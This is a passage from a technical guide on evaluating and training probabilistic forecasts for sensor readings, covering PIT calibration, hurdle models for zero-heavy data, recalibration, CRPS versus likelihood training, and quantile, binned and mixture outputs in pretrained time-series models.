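where F(y−) is the forecast probability of a reading strictly below y, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits this version to Brockwell. For a sensor that never reads below zero, F(0−) is 0, so the PIT of a zero is a random number between 0 and 1 − π. For the rain gauge with π = 0.3, a dry hour gets a random PIT between 0 and 0.7, and an hour with 3 mm gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.594 = 0.88. *Probabilistic quantitative precipitation field forecasting using a two-stage spatial model* (2009) gives the upper limit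 as the probability of precipitation, which must be a slip. With π = 0.3 that rule would leave the range from 0.3 to 0.7 empty.

If the sensor can also read below zero, the PIT of a zero lies between πG(0) and πG(0) + 1 − π.

Two analysts with the same forecasts will get slightly different histograms because their random numbers differ. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without randomness that spreads each reading evenly between F(y−) and F(y) instead of placing it at a single point. This method also works for hurdle forecasts and is preferable for short series, where the random numbers can create or hide a bump in the histogram.

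A Gaussian forecast fails this test if there are many zeros. In the earlier example with 70% zeros and an exponential distribution for the rest, every zero has a PIT of 0.34 under the Gaussian, so one bar of the histogram holds at least 70% of the readings.

### Checking π and G separately

Errors in the two parts of a hurdle model can cancel in the mean and nearly cancel at some quantiles, but still leave the upper tail wrong. Suppose the forecast for a rain gauge has an hourly probability of rain π = 0.3 and a mean of 3 mm in wet hours, while the truth is π = 0.2 with a mean of 4.5 mm, and the wet-hour amounts follow gamma distributions with shape 2. The expected rainfall is 0.9 mm in both cases, and the forecast's 90% quantile, 3.4 mm, covers 89% of the readings. But the true chance of more than 10 mm is 1.3%, and the forecast gives 0.3%.

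To check π, a reliability diagram groups the forecasts by their value of π and plots the share of non-zero readings in each group against the forecast. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) states that events with a forecast probability p should occur a proportion p of the time. In the example, the group forecast at 30% would have an observed share of 20%. Random variation limits the precision of this check. With 1,000 independent forecasts of 10%, an observed share between 8% and 12% is consistent with good calibration, and the share varies more when readings come in long dry and wet runs. Sensors with rare events also need groups with equal numbers of forecasts instead of equal ranges of π, since nearly all their forecasts are close to zero.

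The PIT of G, calculated on the non-zero readings alone, tests whether the forecast amounts are calibrated. It is a special case of the conditional PIT in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026), which restricts a forecast to an interval of outcomes and rescales it. Restricting a hurdle forecast to values above zero and rescaling it gives G. In the rain example, this test clearly shows the error, because 27% of wet hours exceed the 90% quantile of G when only 10% should.

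Checking calibration on only the non-zero readings is fair here, because G forecasts only those readings and a correct G has evenly spread PITs on them. The same selection made the earlier CRPS comparison misleading.

The opposite error is to forecast zeros that do not occur in the data. The Gaussian wind speed model did this by moving its probability of negative speeds to exactly zero, at a site where average speeds almost never fell below 1 m/s. Gneiting and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the average of the forecast distribution functions with the observed distribution. This comparison suits hurdle models well because an error in the overall share of zeros appears as a gap at zero.

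### Intervals that contain only zero

Suppose a sensor reads zero 97% of the time, and the forecast is correct. The 5% and 95% quantiles are both zero, so the central 90% interval is the single point zero, and it covers 97% of the readings. A forecast with π = 0.001 instead of 0.03 has the same interval and coverage, even though it underestimates the probability of a nonzero reading thirtyfold. The two forecasts differ at the 99% quantile, which is the 66.7% quantile of G for the correct forecast but still zero, with only 97% coverage, for the other.

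Coverage also misleads when zeros are less common. If between 5% and 95% of readings are zero, the lower limit of the 90% interval is zero and no reading lies below it, so a correct hurdle forecast covers 95% of readings. In the example with 70% zeros and an exponential distribution for the non-zero readings, the hurdle interval runs from 0 to 1.79. The Gaussian interval with the same mean and variance runs from −0.87 to 1.47 and covers 93%. An analyst who picks the forecast with coverage closest to 90% would choose the Gaussian, even though its interval is wider and its distribution has the wrong shape.

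One-sided limits above zero avoid the problem. In this example, the hurdle forecast's 90% quantile is 1.10, and exactly 90% of readings are at or below it.

### Coverage of an average is not coverage of a reading

Some studies of hurdle models report a different kind of coverage. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (Souto, Wang and Shuryak, 2026) simulated clinical data in which 40 to 50% of outcomes were zero, and fitted several models to samples of 500 patients. For a gamma hurdle model with linear effects of patient characteristics, the table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect of treatment on a patient's expected outcome, and how often they contained the true probability of a non-zero outcome.

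| Simulated data | Treatment effect, straight-line truth | Treatment effect, curved truth | Non-zero probability, straight-line truth | Non-zero probability, curved truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal amounts | 94.9% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Gamma amounts | 93.7% | 74.1% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Tweedie | 95.0% | 81.4% | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The curved case with gamma amounts is the most useful one for forecasters because coverage fell to 74% even though the gamma distribution was correct. The model could not represent how the outcome depends on the inputs. Estimation also diverged in 4 or 5 of every 100 simulated data sets. The estimated probability of a non-zero outcome was less affected, so most of the loss must have come from the amounts.

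These figures don't apply to prediction intervals for new readings. An interval for an expected value narrows as data accumulate, so a small bias can greatly reduce its coverage. Suppose a model's estimate of the mean has a bias of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1, both in units of the noise standard deviation. Its 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean about 48% of the time, while its 95% interval for a new reading still contains the reading about 94% of the time.

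Frazier and Wang's simulations show the same effect when a Gaussian model estimates the 95% quantile of gamma-distributed data. The 95% intervals for that quantile contained the true value in 50.5% of trials with 100 observations but in only 10% of trials with 500, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around a wrong value.

Intervals can have high coverage and still be too wide to use. In Souto and colleagues' study, a flexible mixture model's intervals covered 100% of the treatment effects in the first row of the table but were 11 times as wide as the gamma hurdle model's.

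### Recalibrating a forecast

Forecasters can correct miscalibration after training by using held-out readings. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) describes two common methods. One is isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that converts each forecast probability into the observed one. For the Gaussian forecast of Student-t readings, the curve would show that the Gaussian's 99.89% interval covers 99% of readings, so the operator should use that interval as the 99% limit.

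Conformalised quantile regression adjusts one interval directly. For each held-out reading, the forecaster computes the distance to the nearer limit, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside. For a 99% target and n readings, the forecaster sorts these distances in ascending order, takes the one at rank 0.99(n + 1), rounded up, and moves both limits outwards by that amount. In the example, the Gaussian's ±3.64 would become about ±4.60. The adjusted interval covers at least 99% of new readings on average, whatever the distribution, provided the held-out and new readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A 99% interval needs at least 99 held-out readings, and far more for a stable result, because even with 1,000 the adjustment is set by the tenth-largest distance.

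Neither method corrects errors that cancel out on average. The mixture of three faulty forecasts in the first example already has a nearly flat PIT histogram, so isotonic regression would leave it almost unchanged. For the sensor with different noise by day and by night, the forecaster would need a separate correction for each period. The held-out data also contain no information about values above their largest reading, which limits how well recalibration can correct the tail. A Student-t head can extrapolate beyond that reading if its ν is about right.

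Sensor drift breaks the assumption behind both methods. If a forecaster calibrates a 90% interval when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and wear then raises that to 1.5, coverage falls to 73%. Debnath and Mia note that the calibration of electricity-load forecasts deteriorates severely in extreme weather, when operators need it most. Recalibrating on a moving window of recent readings helps with slow drift. A short window adapts faster but contains few tail readings. Neighbouring readings are also similar, so a day of minute-by-minute data contains less information than 1,440 independent readings would.

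Repeated zeros can also leave conformal intervals with more coverage than intended. The hurdle interval from 0 to 1.79 covers 95%, but suppose the forecaster wants exactly 90%. Of the held-out readings, 25% lie inside the interval and have negative distances, 70% are zeros on the lower limit with a distance of zero, and 5% lie above the interval. The distance at the 90% rank is therefore zero, so the interval doesn't change. Moving the lower limit inward at all would exclude every zero and leave less than 25% coverage. The guarantee of at least 90% holds, but this adjustment can't remove the excess. Adjusting only the upper limit avoids the problem as long as that limit is above zero.

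For hurdle models it is better to recalibrate π and G separately, because the same point on a single curve for F can affect either the probability of a zero or the distribution of non-zero readings, depending on π. In a rain forecast, the curve's value at 0.9 sets the probability of a zero when π = 0.1, but adjusts the amount of rain when π = 0.3. Correcting an error in G during rainy spells would therefore change the probability of a dry hour in other weather. Isotonic regression on whether each reading is zero corrects π using every reading, and a second curve, fitted to the PITs of G, uses only the non-zero ones. At a sensor with 97% zeros, 10,000 held-out readings leave about 300 for the second curve, and only about three of them lie above the 99% quantile of G.

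## Should the model be trained on likelihood or on CRPS?

Likelihood is the better default for a Student-t or hurdle head because it estimates ν more reliably and keeps the probability of a zero separate from the size of the nonzero readings. CRPS is often the better loss for a Gaussian head on data with outliers, if the operator needs only the middle of the distribution.

### When the family is right

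Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that, given enough data, training on any strictly proper score recovers the true distribution if the chosen family contains it. Otherwise, each score leads to a different approximation.

With limited data, likelihood training gives somewhat more precise estimates. For large samples of Gaussian readings, CRPS training needs about 5% more readings than likelihood training to estimate μ equally well, and about 24% more for σ. Jordan and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 500 Gaussian readings and found that CRPS estimates of σ varied slightly more than likelihood estimates. The difference was larger in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, a 2013 paper on joint extremes, where CRPS was about half as efficient as likelihood in the one model that allowed a direct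 comparison.

### A Gaussian with outliers

The slopes of the two losses show why they part when there are outliers. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the slope with respect to σ is

(1 − z²)/σ for the negative log-likelihood, and 2φ(z) − 1/√π for the CRPS.

A negative slope of the loss with respect to σ pushes σ up. At σ = 1, a spike at z = 20 has a slope of −399 under likelihood and −0.56 under CRPS. A reading at the centre has a slope of 1 under likelihood and 0.23 under CRPS. One spike therefore offsets about 400 central readings under likelihood, but fewer than three under CRPS.

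In the earlier example with 1% of readings at ±20, the likelihood fit had σ = 2.23, while the CRPS fit has σ = 1.02, almost the true spread of the ordinary readings. The CRPS fit's 50% and 90% intervals cover 50% and 90% of readings, but its 99.9% interval covers only 98.9%. Each spike gets a log score of 193.

When the tails are smooth, CRPS training gives intervals that are too narrow over a wider range. The table compares the CRPS fit to the previous section's Student-t readings (ν = 4, σ = 1) with the likelihood fit, which is the Gaussian with the same variance as the readings.

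| Promised coverage | Likelihood fit, σ = 1.41 | CRPS fit, σ = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.6% | 52.9% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.2% |

For a Gaussian forecast, the log score also penalises a σ that is too small more than one that is too large by the same factor, while the CRPS does the reverse. Buchweitz and Romano (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that many proper scores have this kind of asymmetry. If the true σ is 1, the average log score is 0.81 worse than that of the true distribution for a forecast with σ = 0.5, and 0.32 worse for one with σ = 2. For the CRPS, the differences are 0.05 and 0.09. A model that cannot fit the data exactly will therefore tend towards wide forecasts under likelihood and narrow ones under CRPS.

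The choice matters less for a Student-t head because its likelihood already limits the influence of outliers. At ν = 4, a spike at z = 20 offsets the scale gradient from about four central readings, which is much closer to the CRPS figure than to the 400 for a Gaussian likelihood.

### Weather forecasts trained both ways

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, tested this on temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe, using about 581,000 pairs of forecasts and readings. Their regressions compute μ and σ from the mean and spread of a weather model's 50 forecasts. They fitted a separate regression for each place and forecast horizon, with one constant ν in the Student-t version.

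At an Alpine site, the Gaussian trained on CRPS had narrower 90% intervals than the one trained on likelihood at every horizon. At some horizons, the likelihood version's intervals covered too many readings and the CRPS version's covered too few. With a Student-t output, the two training methods gave nearly identical interval widths and calibration. Across all places and horizons, the Student-t had a better CRPS than the Gaussian in 80% of cases when trained on CRPS and in 86% when trained on likelihood.

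The estimates of ν differed somewhat more. The median was 8.9 under likelihood and 11.5 under CRPS, and the upper quartiles were 14 and 21, so CRPS training gave lighter tails. At the Alpine site, ν was lower at night than in the afternoon, which suggests that one constant ν was too simple.

Gebetsberger and colleagues conclude that a difference between the likelihood and CRPS fits is a sign of the wrong distribution. Forecasters can easily check for this by training the same output head with both losses and comparing the widths of the prediction intervals.

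The average CRPS can change little even when prediction intervals differ noticeably in width. Baran and Lerch (2015), in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, fitted a mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal distribution to wind speeds at 228 German stations, once by maximizing the likelihood and once by minimizing the CRPS. The likelihood version's intervals were 13% wider (8.72 m/s compared with 7.71 m/s) and covered 95.8% of readings, close to the nominal 96.1%, while the CRPS version's covered 94.3%. Yet the average CRPS differed by only 0.4%. On a smaller set of forecasts for ten Hungarian cities, the two versions' intervals had almost the same width and coverage.

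### Why CRPS training says little about ν

For a distant reading, the CRPS of a Student-t is about |y − μ| − cσ, with c = 0.74 at ν = 4 and 0.62 at ν = 10. Lowering ν from 10 to 4 at the same σ improves the CRPS by about 0.12σ, whether the reading is 10σ or 1,000σ away. The log score improves by 5 at 10σ and by 32 at 1,000σ. Under CRPS, an outlier's distance therefore provides almost no information about the weight of the tail.

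Adjusting the scale can also hide an error in ν. Suppose the readings come from a Student-t with ν = 4 and σ = 1, and the forecast has ν = 10. If training adjusts the forecast's scale to 1.11, its average CRPS is only 0.07% worse than the true distribution's, which is probably less than the difference between two training runs of the same network. The average log score is worse by 0.017 per reading, or about 17 in total log-likelihood over 1,000 readings.

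Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, found a similar pattern for another tail parameter. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution, whose shape parameter ξ sets the weight of the upper tail, to 3,104 days of peak wind data from Valkenburg in the Netherlands. When they varied ξ, the CRPS had a flatter minimum than the log score, but the likelihood and CRPS estimates differed by less than two standard errors. The CRPS forecasts were the sharpest, with an average standard deviation of 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.51 m/s under likelihood. They also scored slightly better at high thresholds, but those differences were well within the sampling error.

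### What no score can establish about a tail

Under any proper score, not just the CRPS, a forecast with the wrong tail can do almost as well as the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, assuming only that the set of allowed forecasts contains a distribution Q with a heavier tail than the true distribution P, and all mixtures of Q with P.

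The proof mixes a small share λ of Q into P. The tail of the mixture is at least λ times the tail of Q, so it is heavier than that of P however small λ is. The average score exceeds the best possible one by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × (average score of P − average score of Q, when Q is true),

which goes to zero as λ does.

For example, suppose the true distribution P is standard normal and the forecast is a mixture of 99.9% P and 0.1% Student-t with ν = 2. Compared with forecasting P itself, the mixture raises the average CRPS by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the average log score by at most 0.001. But the mixture has infinite variance, and for a sensor that reports once a minute it predicts a reading beyond ±10 about every 70 days, while P would practically never produce one.

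Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) object that such a difference may appear only at values too extreme ever to be observed, and that forecasters routinely fit tails by likelihood. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need a high quantile instead of the tail index, and scores can evaluate quantiles. With enough data, an operator can therefore test a 99.9% limit, but a learned ν is best treated as an extrapolation beyond it.

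### Weighting the CRPS above a threshold

The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold τ:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫_τ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The threshold-weighted CRPS for values above a threshold τ equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing every value below τ with τ, in both the forecast and the reading. It therefore depends on the total probability the forecast puts below τ, but not on how that probability is distributed.

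Suppose the cold store has an alarm limit of τ = 5 °C. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, every reading below the limit scores 0.00005 °C with the Gaussian forecast (μ = 4 °C, σ = 0.5 °C) and 0.0008 °C with the Student-t (same μ and σ, ν = 4). The open-door reading of 9 °C scores 3.99 °C with the Gaussian and 3.94 °C with the Student-t. The Student-t therefore scores better on average only if the door is open in at least one reading in about 70. Because the score is proper, a heavier tail than the data justify doesn't improve the expected score.

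Giving extreme readings more weight makes the loss improper. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues tried this with a weight that increases with the observed wind speed. Their model's CRPS on extreme winds was 26% better than that of a model trained normally. But on all the data, it predicted extremes far too often, and its score for predicting whether the wind would exceed a threshold was 18% worse.

They then trained on the threshold-weighted CRPS, using two-day wind forecasts for 124 British stations, and tested on the following 15 months. With τ set to each station's 90th percentile, the threshold-weighted CRPS improved by about 1.3% on average, and the tail was better calibrated at high thresholds. However, forecasts of the body of the distribution got worse, and the ordinary CRPS was 3.6% worse with a truncated normal output and 2.9% worse with a truncated logistic. Training also needed data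 from many stations, since a single station gave little improvement in the score.

In one simulation, they estimated the centre of a normal component and the tail parameter of a heavy-tailed component together. The CRPS identified only the centre, and the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) identified only the tail parameter, so it makes sense to combine them as CRPS + γ × twCRPS. With γ = 20 and the truncated normal, the combination kept most of the gain on extremes, and ordinary CRPS worsened by 1.6% instead of 3.6%.

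Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues used γ = 5 and a threshold of 12.5 m/s on three-day wind forecasts for the British stations. Their measure of tail miscalibration fell by 45%, while the CRPS worsened by 0.09% and overall miscalibration by 14%. When they instead added the tail measure to the loss, it fell by 65%, but overall miscalibration almost tripled and the CRPS worsened by 4.8%. They also found that neural networks and generative models trained on the CRPS had miscalibrated tails, so a more flexible model was not enough to fix the problem.

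### The two losses for a hurdle model

Under likelihood, the penalty for a confident but wrong π has no limit. If 0.2 mm of rain falls, the classifier's part of the loss is 6.9 when the forecast gave rain a probability of 0.001, and 13.8 when it gave one in a million. Under CRPS, the loss in both cases is about 0.2 mm, the size of the reading.

That may suit an operator who cares about millimetres, but it makes π harder to learn. By the CRPS formula for a hurdle forecast, the slope of the loss with respect to π is

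−2 ∫₀^y H(z) dz + 2π CRPS(G, 0),

where H(z) is the forecast probability that a non-zero reading exceeds z. For the earlier rain gauge, with π = 0.3 and a gamma distribution with mean 3 mm as G, an hour with 3 mm has a slope of −3.25, which pushes π up. An hour with 0.2 mm has a slope of +0.73. It pushes π down, although it rained.

These pushes average out correctly if G is right, but errors in G distort π. Suppose 30% of hours are wet and the amounts follow an exponential distribution, but the forecast's exponential G has a mean 50% too high. The average CRPS is then best at π = 24%. Under likelihood, the best π is still 30% whatever G is, because the loss has separate terms for π and G.

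CRPS training also corrects confident mistakes slowly. If the network computes π by applying a sigmoid to a raw output a, the CRPS slope with respect to a contains the factor π(1 − π), which is tiny when π is near 0 or 1. At π = 0.001, an hour with 3 mm of rain gives a slope about 230 times smaller under CRPS than under likelihood. The two slopes are in different units, but the CRPS slope goes to zero as π does. A hurdle model trained on CRPS alone may therefore stay too confident that the value will be zero.

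A simple remedy is to train π with binary cross-entropy and G with CRPS on the non-zero readings only. The sum of the two losses is still a proper score, and outliers among the non-zero readings have a limited effect on G.

### Closed forms, samples and gradients

The closed-form CRPS makes training with a single Gaussian or Student-t as simple as with likelihood. Mixtures are harder: the CRPS of Baran and Lerch's wind-speed mixture has no closed form, so they integrated numerically and reported very long optimisation times. In a later paper, *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2017), they gave up on fitting a mixture of two rain distributions with a mass at zero in one step because of problems with the optimiser. They suspected that the loss did not change smoothly with the parameters.

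An alternative is to estimate the CRPS from N samples, X₁ to X_N:

(1/N) Σ|X_i − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σ|X_i − X_j|.

The second sum includes each sample's zero distance from itself, which makes the estimated spread too small and favours narrow forecasts. With Gaussian readings, a network that minimises this estimate learns a σ that is 17% too small for N = 10 and 2% too small for N = 100. Dividing the second sum by 2N(N − 1) instead removes the bias. For the threshold-weighted CRPS, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues found sampling slower and much less robust than the closed form. For a hurdle model, it is better to sample only from G and put π into the formula, because a random yes/no draw has no useful gradient with respect to π.

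CRPS has an advantage early in training, when a network's forecasts may be far from the data. For a Gaussian forecast, the pull of a reading on μ under CRPS is 2Φ(z) − 1, which approaches ±1 for distant readings, so the network moves steadily towards them. Under a Student-t likelihood, the pull of distant readings fades to zero.

However, noisy sensors dominate training on CRPS, as they do a plain average of scores. If one sensor has ten times the noise of another, a forecast σ that is 10% wrong worsens the CRPS ten times as much on the noisy sensor, but worsens the log score equally on both. Dividing each sensor's readings by a fixed scale corrects the imbalance between sensors, but not between quiet and busy hours of the same sensor.

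### Mixed losses

A weighted sum of the log score and the CRPS is proper if the weights are positive and don't depend on the reading. Adding other terms, such as Toto's Cauchy loss, can make the sum improper. The weights need tuning because the CRPS changes with the units and scaling of the data.

*Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Mihalina, 2026) added a penalty on the width of the prediction interval to the CRPS loss of a Gaussian network for temperature. The intervals became 8.2 to 12.5% narrower without worsening the CRPS and with a minimal drop in coverage. The penalized loss is not proper, because a forecaster who knows the true distribution could lower it by reporting a narrower one. The unchanged CRPS is also weak evidence that the narrower intervals are better. If the true distribution has σ = 1, a forecast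 with σ = 0.9 has an average CRPS only 0.3% worse, but its 90% interval covers 86% of readings.

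## When is a quantile, binned or mixture output the better choice?

A quantile output is better when training data are plentiful and the operator needs only the middle of the distribution. A binned output suits readings that have a known range and values that repeat exactly. A mixture output suits a sensor that switches between levels, if training stays stable. A Student-t or hurdle output is usually safer for setting alarm limits beyond the observed data or for a sensor with a short record.

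### Quantiles and the pinball loss

A quantile head outputs one number for each of a fixed set of levels, such as 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. Training minimises the pinball loss at each level. Averaged over many readings, the slope of this loss at a predicted value q for level p is F(q) − p, where F is the true distribution function. The loss is therefore lowest at the true p-quantile, whatever the distribution's shape.

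Integration by parts shows that the average pinball loss over all levels is half the CRPS. Here F is the forecast's distribution function. Twice the pinball loss, integrated over the levels below F(y), equals the integral of F(z)² up to y. Integrated over the levels above F(y), it equals the integral of (1 − F(z))² from y onwards. These two integrals add up to the CRPS. Nine levels approximate it fairly well. For a standard normal forecast, twice the nine-level average is 0.247 at a reading of 0, where the exact CRPS is 0.234, and 4.60 at a reading of 5, where it is 4.44.

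Outliers do little damage to quantile forecasts. When a reading is above the predicted 90% quantile, the gradient of the quantile loss has size 0.9, whether the miss is 0.1 or 10,000. Several recent models also compress the data before computing the loss with the function arcsinh(x) = log(x + √(x² + 1)), which is nearly linear close to zero and logarithmic far from it. The burst in the earlier Toto example, 31,600 after scaling, becomes 11.1. Because arcsinh is an increasing function, converting a 90% quantile back gives the 90% quantile in the original units. However, converting back magnifies errors. For a value as large as the burst, an error of 0.5 on the compressed scale multiplies or divides the forecast by 1.65.

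Separately predicted quantiles can also cross, so that the predicted 80% quantile lies above the 90% one. Sorting them fixes this and always lowers the total pinball loss.

When many readings are zero, several quantiles should equal zero. Suppose 73% of readings are zero and the rest are positive. The distribution function jumps from 0 to 0.73 at zero, so the best 70% quantile is exactly zero. But the average pinball loss has a slope of only 0.03 just above zero, compared with −0.70 just below it, so an imperfectly trained network will tend to output a small positive number. Even perfect deciles only show that the probability of a zero is between 70% and 80%, whereas a hurdle model outputs that probability directly.

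### Bins

A binned output divides the range of values into intervals and predicts a probability for each, as a classifier would. *Baguan-TS* (2026), a pretrained transformer, normalises each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over its recent past and divides the range from −10 to 10 into 5,000 equal bins. A softmax converts the network's 5,000 raw outputs into forecast probabilities that add up to 1. The forecast mean is the probability-weighted average of the bin centres, and adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin gives the quantiles.

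A bin can hold a mass at zero. For the All of Us step counts, which have a mean of 304 and a standard deviation of 670, each bin is 2.7 steps wide. The bin containing zero runs from −1.5 to 1.2 steps, so it combines hours with no steps and hours with one step, which hardly matters. The grid's upper limit of about 7,000 steps is more of a problem, because an hour of running at 160 steps a minute is 9,600 steps.

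Rare events can fall outside the bins even if they are always the same size. If a share p of the past readings are events of equal size and the rest are zero, normalisation puts the events at √((1 − p)/p), which is above 10 when p is below about 1%. For a sensor with one event in 1,000 readings, an event lies at 31.6, far beyond the last bin. Dividing by the mean of the non-zero readings instead, as for a hurdle model, would avoid this.

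The usual loss for bins is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the bin that occurred. Outliers have a limited effect on training, as they do for a hurdle's classifier. However, cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins, so it penalizes probability misplaced by one bin as much as probability misplaced by 1,000.

*Beyond MSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinal cross-entropy instead. At each boundary between bins, it computes the binary cross-entropy between the true and predicted probabilities of falling below the boundary, then sums the results. In one of its examples, the true probabilities of three bins are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Forecast A gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and forecast B gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Plain cross-entropy is lower for B (1.03 compared with 1.19, in natural logarithms), although B puts half its probability in the bin farthest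 from the most likely one. Ordinal cross-entropy is lower for A (1.40 compared with 1.53).

The CRPS is also a sum over the two boundaries, but it adds squared gaps instead of cross-entropies. It is 0.26 for A and 0.32 for B, which gives the same ranking. Wang and colleagues found that a linear model trained with ordinal cross-entropy beat five other networks in tests on seven public data sets. They measured only squared and absolute errors, so the tests show better point forecasts without evaluating the predicted distributions.

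Spreading each training label over neighbouring bins with a narrow Gaussian also teaches a model the order of the bins. Elmatad (2026), in *Discrete Tokenization Unlocks Transformers for Calibrated Tabular Forecasting*, did this for the race times of 600,000 runners, using more than 270 bins. The paper measured calibration as the largest gap between the distribution of the PITs and a uniform distribution. When the smoothing width grew with the bin width, the best-calibrated checkpoint had a gap of 0.0045, against 0.0107 with plain cross-entropy. At the most accurate checkpoints, the gaps were 0.026 and 0.029 respectively, and fixed widths of 4 and 10 seconds did slightly worse than no smoothing. The benefit is therefore small unless the forecaster also selects the checkpoint for calibration.

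On sensor data, smoothing would also spread the labels for zeros into neighbouring bins. If the Gaussian's standard deviation is one bin width, a zero at the centre of its bin keeps only 38% of its label in that bin, so labels for exact zeros should stay unsmoothed. Elmatad also notes that the grid has no overflow bins, so times outside its range are clipped. An overflow bin would let the model predict the probability of an extreme reading, but not its size.

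### Mixtures

A mixture output predicts K distributions and a weight for each, and its density is the weighted sum of their densities. It gives a density at every value, and you can sample from it by choosing a component and then drawing from that component. Its quantiles have no closed form, so the first version of Moirai, Salesforce's forecasting model, estimated them from about 100 samples per time step.

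A mixture's tail is as heavy as that of its heaviest-tailed component, so including a Student-t gives it a heavy tail. However, exact zeros can make its likelihood grow without limit. With a single Student-t, this happens only if the share of zeros exceeds ν/(1+ν). With a mixture, it can happen even if only one reading in a million is zero, because one component can shrink onto the zeros while the others cover the remaining readings. A floor on σ limits this effect, but it is better to make one component a point mass at zero and the others continuous, which turns the mixture into a hurdle model with a flexible G.

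### One reading in a thousand

Suppose a model forecasts nine quantiles of the cold store's temperature, from 10% to 90%. The median is 4.00 °C and the 90% quantile is 4.77 °C. The operator wants a limit that only one reading in a thousand exceeds, but the nine quantiles don't determine that limit. Each row of the table shows a symmetric distribution with the same median and the same 10% and 90% quantiles.

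| Distribution | 80% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.50 °C | 5.39 °C | 5.85 °C |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 4.49 °C | 5.54 °C | 6.31 °C |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 4.47 °C | 5.87 °C | 7.59 °C |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 4.46 °C | 6.13 °C | 8.78 °C |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 4.43 °C | 6.83 °C | 13.08 °C |

The deciles differ by at most 0.08 °C between any two rows, but the 99.9% limits differ by more than 7 °C. A fitted Student-t does give a 99.9% limit, but that limit depends almost entirely on ν, which is hard to estimate. The quantile output at least doesn't imply more precision than the data can support.

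Adding outer quantiles helps only up to the outermost one. A 99% quantile would separate most of the rows in the table. Between quantiles, forecasters usually interpolate linearly, which places tail quantiles too far out. For a standard normal distribution, interpolating between the 95% and 99% quantiles gives a 97.5% quantile of 2.07 instead of 1.96, so a nominal 95% interval covers 96.2% of outcomes.

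Deciles can also give poor estimates of totals. In the earlier example with 1% of readings at +20, the true mean is 0.2, but the nine deciles average about 0.02.

### How much data each output needs

If the family is right, a parametric output needs fewer readings than a quantile output to estimate a quantile equally well. Suppose 1,000 readings come from a Student-t with ν = 4 and σ = 1, whose 99% quantile is 3.75. Estimating that quantile directly from the sorted readings gives a standard error of 0.36. Fitting a Student-t reduces it to 0.21, or to 0.12 if ν is correctly fixed at 4. For the same accuracy, the direct estimate therefore needs about three times as many readings as fitting all three parameters, and about ten times as many as fitting only location and scale. Real data never follow the family exactly, so the parametric advantage shrinks as the record grows and the error from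 the wrong shape starts to dominate.

A binned output needs more data than a quantile or mixture output because the network has to learn thousands of probabilities. Pretrained models have enough data because they learn from millions of series, but a month of hourly readings from one pump is too little.

### What pretrained models use

Quantile outputs now dominate among the leading pretrained models, and two of these models gave up mixtures for them:

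| Model | Output | Earlier version's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 21 quantiles, 1% to 99% | Bins in the first Chronos |
| Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) | 9 quantiles, 10% to 90% | Mixture of several families |
| Toto 2.0 (Datadog) | 9 quantiles, 10% to 90% | Mixture of Student-t distributions |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | Quantiles, from an optional extra head | Quantiles |

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) chose quantiles for *Chronos-2* to avoid imposing a parametric shape, and added the 1% and 99% levels to cover rare events better. They compared its 90%, 95% and 98% intervals with those of other models that output extreme quantiles, using coverage and a proper score. Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks.

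Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, report that the mixture was less effective in practice and complicated both the model and its training. They also warn that likelihood training can make the variance collapse or explode and that outliers can make its gradients unstable. Khwaja and colleagues had similar problems as they scaled up Toto 2.0. The Student-t mixture became unstable at large activations and diverged when predictions approached zero. Variance collapse would cause this second failure on idle sensors. Heavy tails had stabilised the first Toto but were not enough to stabilise the larger model.

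According to Google Research, the quantile head in TimesFM 2.5 adds 30 million parameters to the model's 200 million and forecasts up to about 1,000 steps ahead. Google has since released weights for TimesFM 3.0. Some older models, such as Lag-Llama, use parametric heads.

### The same network with different outputs

The 22-million-parameter version of Toto 2.0 beats the first Toto on BOOM with a seventh of the parameters. The training data, optimiser, input scaling and decoding changed along with the output head, so this result doesn't show how much the quantile head contributes.

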